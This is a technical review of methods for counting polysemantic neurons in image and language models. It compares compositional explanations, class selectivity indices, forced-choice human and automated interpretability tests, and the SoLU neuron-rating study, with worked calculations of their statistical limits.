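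Noise and the size of the mask lower the score without giving the neuron another meaning, but a missing concept could be a second meaning that the formula would not show. Some of the 88 meaningful neurons may therefore be polysemantic in ways that the judges could have noticed only from the images. The judges would also have missed any meanings that appear at lower activation levels, since the masks contain only the strongest activations.

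A high IoU also doesn't establish that a neuron has a clear meaning. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons matches a formula with an IoU of 0.59, far above anything in their image examples. But the formula requires little more than a noun in the first sentence and the absence of three particular words from the second, and Mu and Andreas mark the neuron's meaning as "unclear". They did not estimate what share of that network's neurons are polysemantic.

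### The authors as judges

The 31% figure is a judgement by the two people who designed the method. They do not report how often they agreed with each other and give no rule for deciding when concepts are unrelated. Some neurons could reasonably have been classified differently. They call neuron 4 polysemantic because it responds to columns and chandeliers, but its formula also includes courthouses, throne rooms and ballrooms, and another judge might have accepted "grand buildings" as a single concept. They accept neuron 20 as a detector of houses and decks, although its formula includes a zen garden and an indoor swimming pool.

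In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that the paper had no experiments with end users. La Rosa and Gilpin later asked 100 people to rate formulas on a scale from 1 (none of the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions) to 5 (all of them did). For the scene network, formulas based on human labels and formulas from the open vocabulary both averaged 3.53, so the raters found them only partly accurate. The raters did not judge whether the concepts in a formula were related to each other, so the study does not test the 31% figure.

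Mu and Andreas also give some evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of a formula. They found a neuron that contributes to the scene category "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's classification changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This suggests that the neuron's second meaning affects the network's output, which is close to the causal condition in the definition by Barez and colleagues. But Mu and Andreas present only a few such cases, and a count based on this test would require many more.

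### Whether a better search would change the count

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates early and can't return to them. The same NeurIPS reviewer raised this concern in 2020, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) later measured how often it happens. Broden's full list of concepts allows about 15 billion three-concept formulas, and a beam search that keeps five candidates scores about 54,000 of them.

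Their algorithm finds the best formula without scoring every one. For each partial formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that adding more concepts could produce. Pixels with only one label are easy to count exactly, so most of the uncertainty comes from pixels with several labels, such as one that is both "water" and "blue". If the upper limit for one partial formula is below the lower limit for another, the algorithm can discard the first. It is guaranteed to find the best formula only among those built by adding one new concept at a time, which excludes some structures, such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".

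Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, a deeper image classifier. The missed formulas were usually only slightly better than the ones it found. Among the affected ResNet-18 neurons, using the best formula raised the mean IoU from 0.073 to 0.077. For about three quarters of those neurons, the best formula used different concepts from the one beam search found, and for the rest it joined the same concepts differently.

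If the 9% also applied to the sample of 128, about twelve neurons would have a different formula, and about nine of those would have different concepts. Even if all nine verdicts changed in the same direction, the polysemantic share would move by only seven points, to 24% or 38%. The real change would probably be much smaller, since a slightly better formula will often leave the verdict unchanged. This calculation is uncertain because La Rosa and Gilpin tested three-concept formulas and kept five candidates, whereas Mu and Andreas allowed ten concepts and kept ten candidates. The wider search sometimes helps, as with neuron 39, where it had already found the combination of pillows, pool tables and swimming pools that the narrower search missed.

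Mu and Andreas describe neuron 30 as a detector of porches. Their ten-concept formula for it, which begins with balcony interiors, reaches an IoU of 0.089. The best three-concept formula combines balcony interiors with tables in dining rooms and scores 0.100. A judge who saw that formula instead might well have called the neuron polysemantic.

For neuron 41, the beam search found a formula with butcher's shops, rubble and meat. The best formula replaces rubble and meat with pink areas of mountains and fits the mask very slightly better, with an IoU of 0.0691 instead of 0.0687. But it is harder to read as a single concept, and a judge would still need the images to decide whether the neuron has one meaning.

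## Class selectivity statistics and why they disagree

The 31% figure for ResNet-18 rests on the judgement of two people. Class selectivity statistics avoid the need for human judges by comparing a neuron's activations on different labelled classes of input, but the result depends heavily on the formula and cut-off the researcher chooses. In one layer of AlexNet, 66% of the neurons tested pass one selectivity test, 0.6% pass another and none pass a third.

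### Three ways to score a neuron

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience. They average a neuron's activation over the images in each class and find the class with the highest average, μ_max. They then compare it with μ_rest, the average over all the other classes:

selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

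The index is 0 if the neuron's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron fires for only one class. At 0.5, its average for the preferred class is three times its average for the other classes, and at 0.9 it is 19 times.

Precision is the share of a neuron's top-activating images that belong to a single class, so it ignores weaker activations. It is adapted from a study in which Zhou and colleagues asked people to name a theme for 60 images, but uses a class label instead of a theme.

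The localist test is the strictest. A neuron passes if every image of some class activates it more than every image outside that class. Some neurons in small networks trained to recall lists of words pass this test.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common classes, and one of its neurons has an average activation of 10 on teapots, 10 on zebras and 0 on each of the other 998 classes. The average over the 999 classes other than teapots is about 0.01, so the neuron's selectivity index for teapots is 9.99/10.01, or 0.998. If teapots and zebras activate the neuron over the same range, its top images are about half teapots and half zebras, so its precision is near 0.5. It also fails the localist test, because many zebra images activate it more strongly than many teapot images do.

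The response to the second class hardly affects the index because the formula averages it with 998 zeros. A neuron could respond equally to 53 unrelated classes and still score above 0.9. With only ten classes, the teapot-and-zebra neuron would score 0.8, so indices from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

The table compares this neuron with three others.

| Neuron's activations | Selectivity index | Precision | Localist test |
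|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on one class, 0 on the rest | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| About 10 on two unrelated classes, 0 on the rest | 0.998 | About 0.5 | Fail |
| About 10 on 100 dog breeds, 0 on the rest | 0.82 | Under 0.1 | Fail |
| 0.9 on one class, 0.8 on the rest | 0.06 | 1 | Pass |

The dog neuron matters most for counting polysemantic neurons. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, so a neuron that detects dogs responds to many classes, even though most people would say it has one meaning. This lowers its score on all three statistics, and it scores below the neuron for teapots and zebras on the index.

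A polysemantic neuron can also pass the localist test. If every teapot produced an activation of 10.1 and every zebra produced 9.9, the teapots would outrank everything else, and precision would also be 1.

Even the formula for the index varies between papers. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the preferred class with the average over all classes, including the preferred one, and uses absolute values in the denominator. With ten classes, a neuron that fires for only one of them scores 1 on the original index but 0.82 on this version.

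### The same AlexNet neurons under different tests

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied all three statistics to AlexNet. Their copy sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and they used the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. They examined most of conv5 and more than half of the two layers after it, fc6 and fc7. The results for the 2,239 neurons they analysed in fc7 were:

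| Test | Neurons that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index above 0.9 | 1,487 | 66% |
| Precision above 0.9 | 14 | 0.6% |
| Localist | 0 | 0% |

No neuron came close to passing the localist test. The best was a neuron in fc7 that responds most strongly to Monarch butterflies, with an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. Only 8% of the Monarch photographs activated it more strongly than every non-Monarch photograph did.

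A similar neuron in fc6 shows that precision doesn't measure how much of a class a neuron detects. Of its top 60 images, 59 are Monarchs, which would make it a butterfly detector under Zhou and colleagues' 75% criterion. But those 59 are only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 Monarchs, and another 72 don't activate the neuron at all.

The index has a different weakness, because images that don't activate a neuron can raise its score. This fc6 neuron's activation is exactly zero for about 83% of all the photographs, which lowers its average for the other classes and raises the index, regardless of what the neuron does when it fires strongly. The hidden neuron with the highest index in the network, 0.94, has a precision of only 0.11 over its top 100 images. Across neurons, the correlation between precision and the index is 0.38. Gale and colleagues point out that a neuron could score 1 on the index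 by responding to a single image.

They also calculated the index for each neuron's second-best class. In fc7 the average was 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the second. One neuron scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so it responds to each between nine and ten times as strongly as to the average of the other classes. The most common class among its top images is orangutans, at 14%. These photographs may share some visual pattern, but the index for maypoles alone doesn't show that the neuron also responds to the other two classes.

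Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, and they rely heavily on false alarms to show this. When they set each neuron's threshold where it best separated one class from the rest, nearly all the images above the threshold belonged to other classes. This standard is demanding for a rare class. Fewer than one in 500 of the photographs are Monarchs, so if a neuron fired for every Monarch and just 5% of the other photographs, about 97% of the photographs it fired for would still not be Monarchs. A more basic problem is that a neuron that detects Monarchs poorly can still be a good detector of something for which ImageNet has no class, such as a wing pattern.

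In a separate test, volunteers looked at images generated to activate each neuron strongly and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of conv5 neurons and 3.1% of fc6 neurons. These shares are far below the 45% of conv5 neurons that people matched to objects in the scene-trained AlexNet, but the test misses many neurons with a single meaning. Only 59% of neurons reached the 80% threshold in the output layer, where each neuron is designed to represent exactly one class.

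The methods can also disagree about what a neuron prefers. For one conv5 neuron, the volunteers saw dogs in the generated images, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its class according to the selectivity index was "monitor".

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Morcos and colleagues found early evidence that networks don't need class-selective neurons, which weakens one reason to think the share of such neurons might reveal something basic about how networks work. They set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective neurons tended to matter less, with a correlation of −0.43. Most of that effect came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

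They also compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training. Batch normalization made neurons much less class-selective but increased their mutual information with the class, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about an image's class. A neuron that carries some information about many classes can have high mutual information and a low selectivity index. Which network appears to have more informative neurons therefore depends on the statistic used.

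Removing neurons from a trained network cannot show whether it needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added the network's average selectivity index to the training objective, with a weight that either rewarded or penalised selectivity. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective.

In ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the average class selectivity index was 0.35 without any penalty on selectivity. A moderate penalty lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as in the ordinary network. At an index of 0.35, a neuron's average activation for its preferred class is about twice its average for the others, and at 0.12 it is only 1.3 times. Rewarding selectivity reduced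 accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and to about 25% at the largest.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had just moved selectivity from single neurons into combinations of neurons. They searched for the combinations with the highest possible index and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew. Some selectivity remained in combinations, especially near the output, but the penalty had not moved all of it there.

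Two networks of the same design and similar accuracy can therefore differ threefold in average selectivity, so it is risky to treat a figure from one training run as typical of that type of network. The less selective network does not necessarily have more polysemantic neurons, since a neuron that detects only fur or only wheels would respond to many classes and have a low index. The experiments covered only convolutional image classifiers.

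### Extreme figures from language models

Some neurons in language models are much better class detectors than any Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet. Dravid and colleagues used one neuron from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. They selected the functions that activated it most, until they had as much code as there was JavaScript in the collection. The selection scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Another neuron they had also identified as active on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection.

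To estimate prevalence, researchers have to choose which classes of text to compare and how large a difference to require, and recent papers have made very different choices.

Ben Chaliah and Dellagi (2025), in *Superposition in Transformers*, merged an English GPT-2 with a copy adapted to French. They call a neuron polysemantic if its average activations on the two languages have a normalised difference below 0.05. By this definition, 1.8% of neurons in layer 4 are polysemantic in the English model, 2.1% in the French one and 3.4% in the merged one. These figures match 14, 16 and 26 out of 768, the width of GPT-2's hidden state (the list of numbers passed from layer to layer), so they may be percentages of positions in that list rather than of neurons in the stricter sense.

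This definition counts a neuron that detects commas in both languages as polysemantic, but not a neuron that fires on both dice and poetry if it does so only in English. Doubling the cut-off to 0.10 would roughly double every figure if the differences are spread fairly evenly near zero. Ben Chaliah and Dellagi doubt that a fixed threshold is reliable, and they go on to use a different analysis based on clusters of activation patterns.

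The figure of over 60% for GPT-2 in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* is the overlap between the top 30% of neurons for two classes of text. These neurons are positions in the hidden state, ranked by average absolute activation. A position with large values on all text will therefore rank near the top for every class, whatever it represents.

The 60% is a share of the top group and equals 18% of all positions (60% of 30%), whereas independent choice would give 9%. The number of classes makes an even larger difference. The same paper uses a dataset with 14 article categories. If each category's top 30% were chosen independently at random, about 95% of all positions would be in more than one top group and would count as polysemantic.

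One definition can count a neuron as polysemantic when the other doesn't. A neuron that averages 5 on English and 4 on French might well be in the top 30% for both, which makes it polysemantic by the overlap rule, but its averages differ by too much for the 0.05 rule. A neuron that averages 0.01 on both languages is polysemantic by the 0.05 rule and almost certainly not by the overlap rule. We can therefore learn very little about GPT-2 from the gap between 3% and 60%.

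Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, identify another way a neuron can seem to have several meanings. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a bank that lends money may be responding to the word "bank". For words with two senses, they took the difference between a neuron's average activations for each sense and divided it by the standard deviation within the senses. Fewer than 1% of neurons scored above 2, their cut-off for distinguishing the senses. That cut-off is strict, since researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

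When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to sentences about words with several senses, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the flagged neurons had a word in common. The share is probably lower in ordinary text, which is less focused on such words. Correcting for neurons that detect words removed between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, depending on the layers included. Ait Hou and Hwa regard these percentages as lower bounds.

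### Toy models whose features are known

All these statistics depend on classes that people chose, which may not be the concepts the network uses. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the concepts. Their data had 512 artificial features, each present in one out of 64 examples on average. They compressed the features into 64 numbers and trained a small network, usually with 1,024 neurons, to recover the original 512.

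Because they knew every feature, they could present each one alone at full strength and record every neuron's response. Their measure, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is:

r = strongest response to one feature / sum of positive responses to all features

If teapots and zebras were two of the features, the neuron that scored 0.998 on the selectivity index would have an r of 0.5. The scores differ because r divides by the total response, so a second feature counts in full no matter how many features the neuron ignores.

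Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, and describe the exact threshold as "an arbitrary choice". It is very strict, since a neuron that responded at 1 to its main feature and at 0.0001 to each of the other 511 would have an r of 0.95 and fail. The choice may matter less here than for AlexNet, because many neurons have an r of almost exactly 1. In one model, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, for a total of 513 neurons, or half of the network. The other four features had neurons with an r between 0.9 and 0.999, so a threshold of 0.9 would have added at least four neurons.

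Training affected the count far more. Among models with the same design and the same error, those trained with a higher learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had many more monosemantic neurons. Starting the neurons with a negative bias, so that they fired only on strong inputs, produced highly monosemantic models at every learning rate tested.

Each of those models also had a distinct group of exactly 65 polysemantic neurons, or 6% of the total, which responded to most of the 512 features. In similar models with a sufficiently negative starting bias, between 30% and 50% of neurons passed the monosemantic cut-off. Many of those that failed had small weights and contributed little to the output, and in one model some hardly ever fired. So even with a complete list of features, a much larger share of neurons failed the monosemantic cut-off than were clearly polysemantic.

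## Forced-choice tests of image model units

Class selectivity statistics depend on which classes are labelled. Forced-choice tests need no labels, because people simply predict which of two new images activates a unit more. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, and for image classifiers people average about 80% when the images come from the extremes of a unit's activation range. People can score almost perfectly on a unit with two recognisable meanings, so the 80% figure is not the share of units with one meaning.

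### How the test works

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the test to compare nine image models. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly or negatively on the other. Two new images, one from each extreme, appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that goes with the strongly activating set. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and nobody has to put the unit's meaning into words.

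For the main comparison, the researchers chose 84 units per model by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Units in narrow layers were therefore more likely to be chosen than units in wide layers, so a model's average score does not weight all its units equally. Many of the units are not neurons in the stricter sense, because they come from convolution and normalization layers, before the non-linear function. The researchers averaged each channel's activation map into a single number per image.

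More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

Accuracy was around 80% for all nine models. They ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, but none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Accuracy was lower when the example images were feature visualizations instead of photographs.

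Accuracy also fell sharply when the new images produced less extreme activations. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same examples but took the new images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even the 99th percentile made the task much harder, and the units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions. The researchers considered whether weaker activations might reflect a different kind of behaviour, which would make the harder task unfair, but thought this unlikely because the distribution of activations has a single smooth peak. However, two unrelated concepts that activate a unit over overlapping ranges can also produce a single peak, so this doesn't rule out a second meaning.

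An average of 80% could mean, for example, that people fully understood 60% of the units and guessed on the rest (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), or that they partly understood every unit. Scores for single units are too imprecise to distinguish these cases. With 30 answers, a unit with a true accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and a unit on which everyone guessed would still score 20 or better about 5% of the time. The researchers did not set a cut-off for calling a unit interpretable, so the study does not give a prevalence figure.

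### Replacing the human judge

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. Their program compares each new image with the two sets of examples. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between an image q and the images in a set E, the estimated probability of a correct answer is:

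p = σ(α × [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The plus signs mark strongly activating images and the minus signs weakly activating ones. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and α sets how quickly the probability moves away from 50%. The researchers fitted α to 5% of the units that people had judged. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 versions of the task.

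Across the units in the 2023 data, the automated score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. The researchers estimated that random variation in the human answers would limit any method to about 0.82. Replacing the similarity measure with LPIPS, an older one, lowered the correlation to about 0.5. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already tried LPIPS on the same task and found that it agreed with people in the early layers of ResNet-50.

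Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the automated score on units that nobody had judged. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They recruited 236 new participants, who were most accurate on the high-scoring units, less accurate on randomly chosen units, and least accurate on the low-scoring ones. The correlation between the scores and the new participants' accuracy was 0.85. This is good evidence that the score predicts how well people will do on the task, but not that the task measures whether a unit has one meaning.

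The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the highest. The neuron for cats and cars came from the same design. Most of the difference between models came from their lowest-scoring units. In the models with the most varied units, one cluster of scores was only slightly above 0.5.

A unit can score high without having learned anything. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. The network's average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate.

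### How units with several meanings score

Suppose a unit responds equally often to cat faces and car fronts, and its nine examples are a random mixture of the two. A participant who has seen both can recognise either. The participant has to guess only if all nine examples show cars and the new image shows a cat, or the reverse. This happens in one trial out of 512, so the expected accuracy is 99.9%.

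More generally, if a unit has n equally common triggers, and participants recognise any trigger they have seen once and otherwise guess, their expected accuracy is:

accuracy = 1 − ½ × (1 − 1/n)⁹

| Unrelated triggers | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 50 | 58% |

Real participants are less attentive than the calculation assumes, but it shows that a few extra meanings lower a unit's score only a little. A unit with ten unrelated triggers could match the average that Zimmermann and colleagues found, and a unit would need dozens to score close to chance.

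A monosemantic unit can score far below the one for cats and cars. A unit might detect a fine woven texture, with examples that include a basket, a tweed jacket, a lizard and a gravel path. Most people would look for a common object and find none. If one participant in five notices the texture and the others guess, accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

The automated version should penalize polysemantic units more than the human version does because it averages over all the examples. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the car examples lower a new cat image's average similarity to the set. If the cat is no more similar to the cars than to the weakly activating images, having two equal meanings halves the total inside the square brackets. A unit that would score 0.95 with one meaning would score about 0.81 with two and 0.57 with ten. A low automated score is somewhat better evidence of several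 meanings than a low human score, but a unit that responds only to a subtle texture could also score low.

### Getting the answer by elimination

Participants can also succeed without understanding what activates the unit. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, a participant can reject the new image that shows corn and choose the other.

To measure how much this helps, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking. These images carry little information about the unit, so people should have scored about 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

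In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But a higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 about 26 of a possible 46, which is 57% in both cases, so I would conclude that the two models are about equal on this test. Either way, 50% is the wrong baseline for a unit that nobody understands.

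### Neurons compared with learned directions

If polysemantic neurons mix several patterns, separating the patterns should make them easier to recognise. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with a similar forced-choice task in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They describe it as a test of visual coherence, meaning how easily people can see a common pattern in the strongly activating images and recognise it in a new one.

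The researchers used 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorization to the whole layer's activations. Here, the method approximates each image's activations as a weighted sum of ten fixed patterns, with no negative weights. Each pattern is a direction in activation space that can combine many neurons. The researchers kept the direction that was strongest in the most images. For a neuron that responds to cats and cars, this direction would ideally represent only one of them.

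The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 met the inclusion requirements. Each participant saw either neurons or learned directions. The second and third experiments made answering by elimination harder by using weakly activating examples from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, so participants might have to compare fish with fish instead of fish with dogs.

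| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. They support the idea that some neurons mix patterns that people find easier to recognise separately, but they do not show how many neurons do so, because a large improvement on a few neurons and a small one on many could give the same average. Colin and colleagues also say they only partly removed the problem of elimination. In contrast, an exploratory test on an image model in the automated study by Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between ordinary units and features from sparse autoencoders, which also learn new directions.

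Colin and colleagues argue that comparing models by their neurons can be misleading. ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same when people judged neurons, but ResNet-50 was ahead by 3.6 points when they judged learned directions. The researchers also measured how concentrated each direction was in a single neuron, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for one neuron. ResNet-50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45, which suggests that ResNet-50 has more superposition. Judging ResNet-50 by its neurons would then make its concepts seem harder to understand than they are.

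This is a fair objection to ranking models by how understandable they are, although it rests on just two networks. It matters less for counting polysemantic neurons, because the count is meant to reflect how concepts are spread across neurons. A greater concern for such a count is that neurons in the two networks scored about the same, so if ResNet-50 does have more superposition, the forced-choice test failed to detect it.

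### Checking descriptions beyond the top activations

Another approach is to ask people whether a written description fits a neuron over its whole range of activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between a neuron's activation on each image and whether the image contains the described concept. Asking people about 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600, so they developed two ways to reduce the cost.

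The first was importance sampling. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples. The researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to estimate which images contain the concept. They then sampled more heavily from images likely to contribute most to the correlation, such as those with both a high activation and the concept. To correct for this, they weighted the images so that one ten times as likely to be selected as in a random sample counted one tenth as much. Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold.

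The other method dealt with raters' mistakes. In a trial with ten ResNet-50 neurons and nine raters per image, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that raters gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), put the rate at 13%, based on five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards. The rate probably depends on how clear the concepts are, and some apparent mistakes may be errors in the ImageNet labels that the researchers treated as correct.

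At this error rate, false positives can outnumber correct labels when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and one rater labels all 50,000, with a 23% chance of error on each. The rater would correctly mark about 38 images as containing the concept and wrongly mark about 11,500.

The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of the probability that the concept was present. With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, two yes votes out of three give a probability of only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yes votes give 66%. The prior can also come from SigLIP's estimate for each image. Combining ratings this way reduced the number needed about threefold, bringing the total saving to about 40-fold.

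In the main study, people rated descriptions from five automatic methods for 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. The best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one designed to describe the whole range of activations instead of just the highest.

Polysemanticity alone is unlikely to explain such a low figure. If a neuron were on for n equally rare, unrelated concepts and off otherwise, a perfect description of one concept would correlate with the neuron's activation at about 1/√n. The correlation would be 0.71 for two concepts and would fall to 0.2 only with 25. Inaccurate descriptions, rating errors and variation in how strongly neurons fire must account for much of the rest.

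## Quick human ratings of language model neurons: the 2022 SoLU study

Judging a language model neuron requires reading text, which takes longer than comparing images. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic limited themselves to a minute or two per neuron. To test whether a new activation function called SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret, they rated neurons from SoLU models and from ordinary ones. In all but the largest models, they judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. Both figures describe how neurons behave when they fire strongly, and the raters' results for the ordinary models differed by about 20 percentage points.

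### How the raters judged a neuron

Three of the authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, a rater skimmed about 20 highlighted snippets, each a few paragraphs long, and checked whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as example rules, so a rule could be narrow or broad.

The neurons came from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest of which had about 50 billion parameters. At each size, the team trained an ordinary model and a SoLU model and picked 60 neurons at random from each. Another 60 came from a control model, for a total of 660. The raters saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from.

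The blinding may not have been perfect. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an online summary of the study, the team said in a companion video that the SoLU neurons were "night and day different to look at". If so, a rater already familiar with both kinds could probably have guessed where many of the neurons came from.

A hurried rater can miss a simple rule or settle on one that further checking would refute. The raters also saw few negative examples, meaning places where the proposed rule applies but the neuron does not fire. One neuron in the larger SoLU models fires on numbers only when they count people. A rater whose snippets contained no other numbers would reasonably mark it interpretable but wrongly describe it as a number neuron.

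In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues could check a neuron's description against its effect on the model's predictions. For example, one neuron seemed to fire on base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. As expected, its output weights raised the probability of random-looking, mixed-case tokens and lowered that of common English words. This check provides much better evidence than a theme in 20 snippets, but it was not part of the 660 ratings.

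### Why SoLU was expected to help

Most language models of the time used an activation function called GeLU, which acts on each neuron separately. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. The softmax function turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of the total. Multiplying each input by its share leaves a dominant input almost unchanged and shrinks the others.

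Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one neuron represents a concept, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU gives about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the concept is spread evenly across all four, with inputs (2, 2, 2, 2), SoLU gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The two input lists have the same size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, but after SoLU the first is nearly four times as large as the second. SoLU therefore weakens the signal from concepts spread across many neurons, which should push training toward giving each concept its own neuron.

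SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. With an extra layer normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread, they performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. The raters judged neurons from these models by their activations before the extra normalization. The control model had the extra normalization without SoLU, to show how much of any improvement came from normalization alone.

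### Results and sampling error

The table gives the shares that Elhage and colleagues report, with a 95% margin of error calculated from the number of neurons.

| Model | Layers | Neurons rated | Judged interpretable | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 to 40 | 240 | About 35% | 6 points |
| SoLU | 1 to 40 | 240 | About 60% | 6 points |
| Ordinary | 64 | 60 | 33% | 12 points |
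| SoLU | 64 | 60 | 42% | 12 points |
| Extra normalization only | 16 | 60 | About halfway between the two | 13 points |

For a share p of n randomly chosen neurons, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60 neurons and a share of 35%, this is 12 points, so the true share for one model could plausibly be from 23% to 47%. Pooling all 300 ordinary neurons reduces the margin to about 5 points. The pooled figure gives equal weight to five models of very different sizes, so it is a fair summary only if the share is similar in all of them. The ratings are consistent with that, but the samples are too small to reveal a modest trend with size.

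The samples are also too small to compare layers, since sixty neurons from a 64-layer model averages less than one per layer. Elhage and colleagues had the impression that SoLU helped most in the early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models, but they based this on browsing neurons, not on the ratings.

Across the four smaller model sizes combined, the gap between SoLU and ordinary models is 25 points, plus or minus about 9, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

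If each neuron received one verdict, the 9-point gap in the 64-layer models is a difference of five neurons out of 60 (20 versus 25, or 33% versus 42%). Its margin of error is about 17 points, so SoLU could have had no effect at this size, or an effect as large as in the smaller models. The data also do not establish the sharp transition that Elhage and colleagues describe at around 50 billion parameters, because the gap shrank by 16 points and the margin of error on that change is about 19.

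"Softmax Linear Units" suggests that the neurons of the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater would be less likely to recognise in two minutes. That would presumably affect ordinary neurons too, yet the share for those neurons hardly changed, at 33% compared with about 35%. However, 60 neurons are too few to rule out a fall of several percentage points.

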